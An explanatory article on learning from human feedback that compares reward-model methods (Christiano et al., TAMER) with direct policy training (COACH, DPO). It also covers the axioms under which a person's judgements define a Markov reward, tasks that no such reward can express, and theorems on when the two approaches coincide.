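# When learning from human feedback needs a reward function, and when it does not

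## What does it mean to learn from human feedback with or without a reward function?

Learning from human feedback is a group of machine-learning methods in which people's judgements of a machine's behaviour determine what it learns to do. Engineers use these methods for tasks that people can judge more easily than they can specify in code, such as tidying a table or answering a question helpfully. Many of the methods use a reward function, which gives a number to an action, an outcome or a whole course of behaviour, with higher numbers for better ones. A program first estimates this function from the feedback and then searches for behaviour that scores highly. Other methods use the feedback to adjust the behaviour directly, without building a separate reward function. Whether a reward function is necessary depends on the task, the data and what "necessary" means.

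Both families take their terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a machine (the "agent") can learn by trial and error to collect reward. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people to train a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. In this task, the state is the tile where the dog stands, and an action is a step to a neighbouring tile. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. One attempt from start to finish produces a trajectory, and the number of decisions in it is the horizon.

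Suppose the dog loses 1 point for every step and a further 10 for each green tile. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. A four-step path across two green tiles has a return of −24 and a six-step detour has a return of −6, so a policy that maximises expected return takes the detour. Many formulas also multiply later rewards by a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that distant rewards count for less. In the same scheme, a language model's state is the user's prompt, its action is the whole response, and the horizon is one step. We can also treat each word or piece of a word as an action, in which case the horizon may be thousands of steps.

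A trainer watching the dog may have no such numbers in mind. She can compare two attempts and pick the better one, rate a single attempt, demonstrate the route herself, or correct the dog by taking over or amending what it did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that a rating has no fixed point of reference, so the rater has to keep her ratings consistent. In a comparison, each attempt is a reference point for the other, but the choice conveys little information. Demonstrations convey more, but they require someone who can do the task, and people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Corrections require less from the person than a full demonstration but more than a rating or comparison.

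### From comparisons to numbers

Turning comparisons into a reward function requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly all the work on the subject uses the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one option a logistic function of the difference in reward. For two trajectories with returns $R(\tau_1)$ and $R(\tau_2)$,

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(\tau_2) - R(\tau_1)\big)}.$$

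The six-step detour has a return of −6, and a safe but slower eight-step route has a return of −8. With this difference of 2, the model predicts that a person will prefer the shorter route about 88% of the time, compared with 50% if the returns were equal. The difference between the detour and the path across the green tiles is 18, so the model predicts that a person will almost certainly prefer the detour.

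The formula depends only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards. Adding the same constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the predicted choice between clips of equal length, as Hejna and Sadigh (2023) note in *Inverse Preference Learning*, so such comparisons cannot determine the zero point of a reward function.

A second formula governs how far training may go in pursuit of reward. Developers of language models usually start from a model that already writes fluently and do not want to wreck it for the sake of a higher score. They keep a copy of the starting policy, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract a penalty for leaving it:

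$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $r$ the reward. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the new policy's probabilities differ from the reference policy's, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. For example, a reference policy might choose between responses A and B with equal probability, where A has reward 1 and B has reward 0. With β at 1, keeping the reference policy scores 0.5. Always choosing A earns a reward of 1 but incurs a penalty of 0.69, for a net score of 0.31. The best policy chooses A about 73% of the time and scores 0.62. With β at 0.1, the best policy almost always chooses A.

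### The two-stage method

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the reward-based approach the form that later work took over. Their system holds two neural networks, a policy and an explicit reward model, and runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm updates it to raise the sum of predicted rewards.
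2. The system picks pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the resulting trajectories. A person marks one clip as better, calls the two equal, or declines to compare them.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the answers so far, by making their Bradley-Terry probability as high as possible.

The refitted reward model then scores the policy's next attempts. The team also allowed for human error by assuming 10% of answers are random, so no predicted probability exceeds 95%, however much the returns differ.

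A reward model reduces the time people must spend giving feedback. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, more than people can watch, so a fitted reward model scores the rest. In these experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons brought the agent close to the performance of reinforcement learning on the true reward. It took 900 comparisons and less than an hour to teach a one-legged simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that had no ready-made reward function. Results were weaker on Atari, where the agents learned a good deal on most of the seven games but on several fell short of agents trained on the real score. The evidence from human raters is also limited, because each of those results comes from a single run.

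In one variation, the team gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, and the reward model captured only part of the goal. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on endlessly. A reward model is reliable only where the feedback has coverage, meaning that the data include the kind of behaviour the trained policy later produces.

Kaufmann and colleagues also note that engineers can test the reward model by itself before any policy depends on it, and that episodes without labels still help to train the policy. Casper, Davies and colleagues report in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) that the two-stage method had by then become the main way to fine-tune leading language models.

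### Training the policy directly

Direct methods train the policy on the feedback itself. Behavioural cloning, which copies demonstrations, makes the actions a person took more probable. Direct preference training, of which Direct Preference Optimization is the best-known example, raises the probability of preferred behaviour relative to rejected behaviour. Game-theoretic methods look for a policy that no other policy beats on average in head-to-head comparisons.

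A loss function in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how preference training can do without a reward model. A policy assigns a probability $\pi(\tau)$ to a whole trajectory, namely the product of the probabilities of its actions. The method treats these as if they predicted the human choice:

$$P(\tau^+ \succ \tau^-) = \frac{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha}{\pi(\tau^+)^\alpha + \pi(\tau^-)^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

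If the policy gives the preferred trajectory a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.01, then with $\alpha = 1$ the predicted probability of the human's actual choice is two thirds, and training increases it. The prediction again uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with $\alpha \log \pi(\tau)$ in place of the return. Some methods measure the log-probability relative to the reference policy, and the resulting score is called an implicit reward.

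For comparisons, the direct approach is older than reward learning. Kaufmann and colleagues trace it to work in 2011 that learned policies from preferences. Reward models later became so dominant that hardly anyone trained policies directly until language model fine-tuning revived the idea.

### TAMER and COACH: what does a trainer's "good" refer to?

Suppose the trainer presses one key for "good" and another for "bad" while the agent acts. Two well-known methods use these key presses differently, and only one of them builds a model that resembles a reward function.

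In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) introduced TAMER, which fits a function $\hat{H}(s,a)$ to predict $H(s,a)$, the trainer's signal for action $a$ in state $s$. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction and ignores everything that comes afterwards, which amounts to a discount factor of zero. Knox and Stone argue that this works because an attentive trainer has already weighed the action's long-term effects before giving the signal. For the same reason, they say $H$ is not an exact replacement for an ordinary reward, which has to be added up over time before it identifies the best action, while $H$ identifies it immediately. In Tetris, agents with human trainers cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game, when most of the rival methods that Knox and Stone listed had learned nothing. The best of those rivals eventually cleared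 hundreds of thousands of lines, after thousands of games.

TAMER assumes that people give roughly the same feedback for an action in a given state, however the agent usually behaves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this assumption with their virtual dog. Participants first watched two episodes in which the dog behaved badly (straight across the green), passably (a safe but slow route) or well. In the third episode every dog took the passable route, and participants rated each step on a scale from −50 to 50. People whose dog had behaved badly gave the first step an average of +9.8, compared with −18.3 from those whose dog had behaved passably and −10.8 from those whose dog had behaved well. A fixed function of state and action cannot give the same step both a positive and a negative value.

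The alternative that they proposed, COACH, reads the signal as a comment on the current policy. Its model of feedback is the advantage,

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s),$$

where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ and then following the policy π, and $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from following π throughout. In the invented figures above, the first step of the eight-step route has an advantage of +16 for a dog that normally crosses the green (−8 against −24). For a dog that normally takes the six-step detour, the advantage is −2. COACH builds no model of the signal at all. It makes the latest action more probable after praise and less probable after blame, in proportion to the signal.

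The dog experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on the policy than that it follows the exact advantage formula. A dog that repeats its usual route has an advantage of zero, yet the participants punished it.

On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that the trainer built up from parts. TAMER could also unlearn a behaviour while being rewarded for it. After a burst of strong rewards for staying still, one weaker reward for the same action lowered TAMER's estimate, and the robot drove off. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and the comparison was qualitative, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often the mechanism matters. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) shows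 that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage, and proves convergence for a modified version. Christiano and colleagues objected that an agent that learns only while the trainer is giving feedback cannot get through the thousands of hours that an Atari game demands.

### Four senses of "necessary"

Knox and Stone describe their setting as a decision problem with the reward removed. Their agents ignore the environment's reward, so the trainer alone determines what counts as good behaviour, although TAMER then learns something close to a reward from the trainer's signals. Other researchers use "reward-free" for agents that explore an environment before anyone has specified a reward. From here on, "reward-free" instead refers to direct methods, which have no explicit reward model.

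Even with that settled, the statement that a reward function is necessary can make four separate claims.

A reward can be necessary in *representation*: one exists, and any solution to the task encodes it, whether or not anyone writes it down. Hejna and Sadigh's method is a good case. It trains the action values $Q$ on comparisons and has no reward network. Yet for a fixed policy each $Q$ corresponds to exactly one reward function, which anyone who knows how the environment responds to actions can recover:

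$$r(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big],$$

with γ the discount factor and $s'$ the next state. The method dispenses with the network and keeps the reward. A bare policy reveals less than $Q$ does, since halving all the dog's penalties would leave its best route unchanged.

The *statistical* claim is that learning without a reward model takes more feedback. Christiano and colleagues estimate that their reward model cut the human effort by roughly three orders of magnitude, but their baseline is having a person reward the agent throughout its training. Testing the claim requires a baseline that learns directly from the same comparisons, without a reward model, and they did not include one.

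Someone who says a reward function is necessary may instead mean that training without one is unstable or intractable, however much feedback there is. This is necessity in *computation*. Hejna and Sadigh take the opposite view. They argue that errors in a learned reward pass into the value estimates and then into the policy, and they report less variation between training runs without a reward network.

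Finally, a reward can be necessary for *reuse*. If a wall blocks the dog's six-step detour, the old policy still sends the dog into the wall, but the penalties for steps and green tiles still rank every remaining route, so a planner can find the new best one. This works only if the reward is accurate for tiles the dog seldom visited before the wall went up, and a reward model fitted to clips of the old behaviour may have had little data on them.

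## Do a person's judgements always define a reward function?

A reward function can be necessary for representing a person's judgements only if one exists. Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that one does. Richard Sutton stated this assumption as the reward hypothesis: every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of some numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what a person's preferences must be like for this to be true. If the preferences meet four conditions, familiar to economists since the 1940s, each whole course of behaviour can be given a number. If they also meet a fifth, that number can be divided into rewards for single steps.

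### Four axioms and a utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern stated the four conditions, or axioms, for preferences among lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. Here each prize is a whole trajectory. Suppose the virtual dog's trainer likes the six-step detour best, the eight-step route next and the path across the green tiles least. The axioms are:

1. Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
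2. Transitivity: if she likes the detour at least as much as the slow route, and the slow route at least as much as the green path, then she likes the detour at least as much as the green path.
3. Independence: if she prefers the detour to the slow route, she also prefers a coin flip between the detour and the green path to a coin flip between the slow route and the green path. The same goes for any other odds and any other third option.
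4. Continuity: some gamble between her best and worst options is exactly as good to her as the middle one.

A person's preferences satisfy all four if and only if there is a utility function over trajectories such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Continuity lets us derive the utilities from her preferences between gambles. If the detour has a utility of 1 and the green path a utility of 0, and the trainer is indifferent between the slow route for certain and a gamble with an 8/9 chance of the detour and a 1/9 chance of the green path, then the slow route has a utility of 8/9. Only the zero point and the unit of the utility function are arbitrary, so the returns of −6, −8 and −24 from the earlier example describe the same preferences, because −8 lies 8/9 of the way from −24 to −6.

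If a person only has to rank a finite list of finished trajectories, completeness and transitivity are enough to assign the trajectories numbers that match the ranking. Independence and continuity matter when outcomes involve chance, and comparing two finished clips tests neither. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of a reward difference comes instead from how often people choose one clip over the other.

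### From a utility to a reward for each step

A utility function already yields a reward of a kind. Let $h$ be the history so far and $t$ the next step, meaning what the agent observes and what it then does. Pay the agent the change in utility,

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

and the payments along a trajectory add up to its utility. But this reward depends on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues point out that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute it. Standard algorithms use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step.

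To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom that they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible continuations, $A$ and $B$, and a step $t$ that might come before either. Putting $t$ in front must multiply the strength of the person's preference between them by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. In terms of utility,

$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big].$$

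When $\gamma(t) = 1$, the person is indifferent between a coin flip that gives "$t$ then $A$" or "$B$" and one that gives "$t$ then $B$" or "$A$". She does not mind whether the extra step $t$ delays $A$ or $B$.

Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if a Markov reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ in $[0,1]$ exist such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

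where $h$ now stands for whatever follows $t$, the empty history has utility 0, and the person always prefers the higher expected utility. The discount can differ from step to step. A constant value below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a value of 1 throughout gives a plain sum. Because these preferences cover histories of every length, and not just clips of equal length, they fix the zero point of the reward and leave only its unit arbitrary.

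In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had earlier used a weaker condition, that adding the same first step to two continuations never reverses the preference between them. Bowling and colleagues show that this condition gives the same formula, except that $\gamma(t)$ may exceed 1.

### The same thing in both rooms

Some simple tasks break the fifth axiom. An agent walks through two rooms and takes action 1 or action 2 in each. The person wants it to do the same thing in both rooms, and doesn't care which thing. The first action has no effect on the second room. With a reward that depends only on the room and the action, the value of taking action $a$ and then action $b$ is

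$$V(a,b) = r_1(a) + \gamma\, r_2(b).$$

It follows that

$$V(1,1) + V(2,2) = V(1,2) + V(2,1),$$

because each side contains all four rewards exactly once. If both matching policies were better than both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger than the right. No Markov reward can therefore express the task. Paying 1 point for action 1 in either room, for instance, gives $V(1,1) = 2$ without discounting, but the mismatched policies get 1 and the other matching policy gets 0.

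Letting the discount vary with the first action does not help. After action 1 the person wants action 1 in the second room, and after action 2 she wants action 2, so changing the first action reverses her preference. Multiplying a preference by a discount of zero or more can weaken or strengthen it but cannot reverse it. Her preferences still satisfy the first four axioms, since a utility of 1 for matching and 0 for not matching represents them.

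The problem goes away if the reward in the second room can depend on the earlier action. If that reward is 1 when the two actions match and 0 when they don't, both matching policies are worth γ and both mismatched ones are worth 0.

Training the policy directly has the same problem. The preference loss described earlier multiplies the probabilities of a trajectory's actions. If the policy's choice in the second room cannot depend on its action in the first, then $\pi(1,1)\,\pi(2,2) = \pi(1,2)\,\pi(2,1)$, and it cannot make both matching trajectories more probable than both mismatched ones. To represent this preference, the policy, like the reward, needs memory of the first action.

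The person might, however, be content with any one acceptable policy. "Always take action 1" is acceptable, and rewarding action 1 makes it the best policy. More generally, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. So if the task is just to produce one such policy, a reward always exists, but it may misrepresent the person's other judgements, as it does here by ranking "always take action 2" last. Skalse and Abate therefore ask for a reward that ranks all policies correctly. Training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

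### Deciding whether a reward exists

The two-room task is the mirror image of an example in which the agent has to take a different action in each of two states. The example comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which considers three ways to define a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each, the paper proves that there are combinations of task and environment where no Markov reward function expresses the task. "Always move in the same direction" on a grid is one such task.

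In a less troubling counterexample, a person accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. Bowling and colleagues rule this out because they derive preferences between policies from the histories the policies produce, and these two policies produce the same histories.

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward or establishes that there is none. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a sum: how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted, times the reward for doing so. The conditions on the unknown rewards are therefore linear. For a set of acceptable policies, the procedure runs as follows:

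1. Compute the expected visits for each acceptable policy and for each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single action.
2. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value, and each of these neighbours to be worse by at least ε.
3. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is positive, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no Markov reward does.

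In the two-room task, the neighbours are the two mismatched policies. The equation above means ε cannot be positive, so the procedure reports that no reward exists. The procedure runs in polynomial time but requires a full description of the environment.

The team also tested 200 random tasks per setting in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Many more tasks had one when the acceptable policies could differ in value, so long as each was better than every unacceptable policy. For example, suppose that only "always take action 2" is unacceptable in the two rooms. A reward of −1 for each use of action 2 then gives the acceptable policies values of 0, −1 and −1 and the unacceptable one −2. People do not choose their goals at random,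 so we cannot infer from these experiments how often a real goal lacks a reward function.

### Several goals, risk and keeping options open

Skalse and Abate study three classes of goals that people plausibly have. The first involves several rewards, such as safety and speed. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. This excludes "safety first, then speed", "make the worst of the scores as high as possible" and "be as fast as possible while keeping safety above a threshold", except in degenerate cases.

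Thresholds can conflict even with the original four axioms. Suppose a driverless taxi must average no more than 10 units of energy per trip and should otherwise be as quick as possible. Route A takes 30 minutes and 10 units, and route B takes 20 minutes and 12 units. B exceeds the limit, so the operator prefers A. Now suppose the operator must choose between a coin flip over A and C and a coin flip over B and C, where route C takes 30 minutes and 6 units. The mixture with A averages 30 minutes and 8 units, and the mixture with B averages 25 minutes and 9 units. Both meet the limit, so the operator now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show with a similar example that such constraints can also violate continuity. Even a reward that depends on the whole history would not reproduce these preferences, because the limit applies to an average over trips,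 not to any one trip.

Pitis (2023) proves in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* that no Markov reward can consistently combine objectives with different discount factors, even as a weighted sum. Suppose two objectives start with equal weight, but one is discounted by 0.9 per step and the other by 0.5. After five steps, the first counts about 19 times as much as the second, and a reward that depends only on the current state cannot represent that shift. Pitis's solution adds one parameter per objective.

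The second class involves risk. Someone may prefer 5 points for certain to an even chance of 11 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent this caution with a concave utility, in which each additional point adds less than the one before. Skalse and Abate prove that, with a fixed discount of at least 0.5, no Markov reward has a return equal to such a utility of the original return. If two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns can differ only in zero point and unit. Intuitively, whether a gamble is worth taking can depend on how many points the agent already has.

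The fixed discount matters to this result. Suppose the utility of an undiscounted total $G$ is $1 - e^{-\alpha G}$, with α positive. If the next step pays $r$ and the remaining steps pay $G$, then

$$1 - e^{-\alpha(r+G)} = \big(1 - e^{-\alpha r}\big) + e^{-\alpha r}\big(1 - e^{-\alpha G}\big).$$

This has the form in Bowling and colleagues' theorem, with a reward of $1 - e^{-\alpha r}$ and a discount of $e^{-\alpha r}$, provided $r$ is never negative. So whether this kind of caution has a Markov reward depends on whether we let the discount vary with $r$.

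Skalse and Abate call the third class modal tasks, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. An example is the instruction "always be able to return to the start". In any one known environment, an ordinary reward function can express this by penalising every state from which the agent cannot return. Someone has to work out which states those are, and the list may be wrong in a different environment. No single reward function expresses the instruction in every environment.

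### Adding memory to the state

When a task satisfies the first four axioms and fails only the fifth, adding information to the state makes a Markov reward possible. In the two-room task, the state "second room" becomes two states, "second room after action 1" and "second room after action 2".

The number of states depends on how much the agent has to remember. Suppose there are 20 rooms and the agent should do the same thing in all of them. If the state contains the full history, there are 1,048,575 possible states in which the agent makes a decision. If it contains only the current room and the first action, there are 39, and a reward function can express the task with a penalty of 1 each time the agent departs from its first action. With more states, each piece of feedback generally covers a smaller part of the problem, unless the learner can generalise between them. Using the smaller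 state also requires someone to know that the first action is what the agent needs to remember.

Several methods are designed to find compact memories. *Rewarding Behaviors* describes an algorithm that takes goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events, and builds an equivalent problem with a larger state and a Markov reward. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (2024) presents a way to learn reward machines, which are small automata that track the events that affect the reward. For goals about the size or spread of the return, the useful memory is a running total, which *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) calls "stock" and adds to the state.

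A language model usually has the memory already, because its reward model scores a complete response together with the prompt and can reward a conclusion for agreeing with the opening sentence. Reward models that score a robot's behaviour one step at a time are more restricted. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, note that many reward-learning methods score behaviour this way and so implicitly assume a Markov reward. They compare 17 ways to specify an objective and argue that none is both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques.

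For goals that no single reward can express, Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms. If a smooth formula combines the expected returns from several rewards, a learner can adjust its policy to raise the combined score directly. The learner still needs the separate rewards.

### Disputes about the axioms

Whether people ought to satisfy the axioms is a separate question from whether they do, and completeness is disputed as a norm. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, who denies that every pair of experiences is comparable, and the economist Robert Aumann, who developed a utility theory without completeness. A person who cannot rank justice against mercy is not indifferent between them, because if she were, a slight improvement in either would settle the choice. Christiano and colleagues' interface for comparing clips offers indifference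 and inability to compare as separate answers.

Bowling and colleagues regard transitivity as uncontroversial for a coherent goal, although people's actual choices sometimes form cycles. They also defend independence: if you prefer an apple to a banana, you should still prefer it when both options carry the same chance of getting chocolate instead. Yet people violate independence in a way the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain million to prefer the 11% chance of one million too.

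Anyone who gives safety absolute priority rejects continuity, because no reduction in travel time would compensate for even a tiny chance of an accident. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 and obtained utilities with several components instead of one. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for sequential decisions with such strict priorities. But absolute priority would make speed almost irrelevant in practice, because speed would matter only between policies with exactly the same accident risk, and two policies almost never have that.

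The fifth axiom is the hardest to defend as a requirement of rationality. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives habit as an example. Consuming more today changes what a person is used to, so the same consumption tomorrow may give her a different level of satisfaction. This is coherent, and so is wanting the same action in both rooms. A violation may just mean that the state leaves out something the person cares about.

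Bowling and colleagues answer the objection that people are irrational by distinguishing a person's goal from their behaviour in pursuing it. A person may choose badly and still have a goal that satisfies the axioms. This reply is weaker when a machine has to learn the goal from the person's choices, because it may fit a reward to judgements that no reward reproduces. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse the resulting policy could be.

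## When do learning a reward and training the policy directly give the same result?

Suppose a person's judgements follow a reward function, and she chooses between responses as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. A developer can then use the two-stage method or train the policy directly on her comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that under ideal conditions both methods produce the same policy. Its direct method, DPO, comes from rearranging the objective of the two-stage method.

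### From a reward to the best policy and back

For a single prompt $x$, the two-stage method looks for the policy with the highest expected reward minus β times its divergence from the reference policy. The divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. Both terms are therefore averages over the same responses, and they combine into one:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

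The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) next rewrites $r/\beta$ as $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, so that the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$-\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}\right].$$

The denominator is not yet a policy, because its values over all responses need not sum to 1. If $Z(x)$ is their sum, dividing by it gives a proper policy:

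$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The objective then becomes

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The factors $\exp(r/\beta)$ are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the best policy.

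| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Best policy | Log of best ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| B | 1 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| C | 0 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

Taking logarithms of the formula for $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

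In the table, each log ratio equals its reward minus $\log Z$, which is 1.309. The differences between the log ratios are therefore exactly the differences between the rewards.

For a language model, nobody can compute $Z(x)$, since it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{47}$ responses of just ten tokens. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels:

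$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. DPO replaces the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. Write $\hat r_\theta(y)$ for the implicit reward of a response, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss for that comparison is minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the choice, which simplifies to

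$$\log\Big(1 + e^{\,\hat r_\theta(y_l) - \hat r_\theta(y_w)}\Big).$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over all the comparisons. It is the usual loss for fitting a reward model, with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output. In the example, people choose A over B, and B over C, about 73% of the time each. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards in each pair differ by $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1. A must then be 2.72 times as probable as B, and B 2.72 times as probable as C. Since the probabilities sum to 1, only the policy in the table satisfies both ratios.

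Each training step makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. The size of the step is proportional to the probability, under the implicit rewards, that the rejected response would be preferred. That probability is one half at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy, and falls to 0.12 once the preferred response's implicit reward is 2 higher. Rafailov and colleagues found that a language model could degenerate without this weighting.

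### A reward up to a shift for each prompt

Writing the reward this way does not restrict which preferences DPO can learn. If two reward functions differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, they predict the same choices and have the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of rewards that differ in this way contains exactly one of the form $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. The last column of the table shows this reward for the example. The result requires a reference policy that gives every response a nonzero probability.

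DPO removes the separate reward model, but its policy necessarily encodes a reward, up to an additive constant for each prompt. Computing that reward requires the policy, the reference policy and β. The policy alone is not enough, because the same policy would have an implicit reward of zero for every response if it were also the reference policy.

Because of the unknown shift, we can't tell whether the best answer to one question is better than the best answer to another. An explicit reward model scores both answers, but comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't show how the reward level differs between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier work set this level by convention, adjusting the rewards to average zero for each prompt.

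### The equivalence theorems

The derivation lets the policy be any probability distribution over responses, but a neural network can represent only some of these distributions. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves two theorems that account for this limit. The theorems assume that a policy builds a response of bounded length token by token, that every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, and that both methods use the Bradley-Terry likelihood with β = 1.

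Let Π be the set of policies that the network can represent. Each policy defines a reward for a whole response, the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$ is the set of all such rewards. The first theorem (2.2 in the paper) makes four assumptions:

1. The set of rewards that the reward model can represent is exactly $\mathcal{R}(\Pi)$.
2. Training finds the exact optimum, both when fitting the reward or policy to the comparisons and when maximising the fitted reward.
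3. There is no reference policy. The second stage maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability.
4. Each optimum is unique. If not, the theorem applies to the sets of optima.

Under these assumptions, the two-stage method produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. Reward fitting and direct training minimise the same loss over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward $\hat r$ is the log-probability of each response under the directly trained policy. The second stage then finds the policy closest to the one proportional to $\exp(\hat r)$, which is the directly trained policy. The network can represent that policy, so the second stage returns it.

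The second theorem (2.3) restores the reference policy and proves the same result for DPO. It keeps the assumptions of a matching reward class, exact optimisation and uniqueness, and adds a realizability assumption. Π must contain the policy that best fits the comparisons among all possible policies, whether or not the loss includes the reference policy. This assumption is needed because DPO's optimum is the policy fitted without a reference, multiplied by the reference policy and rescaled to sum to 1, and a network that can represent two policies cannot necessarily represent their product.

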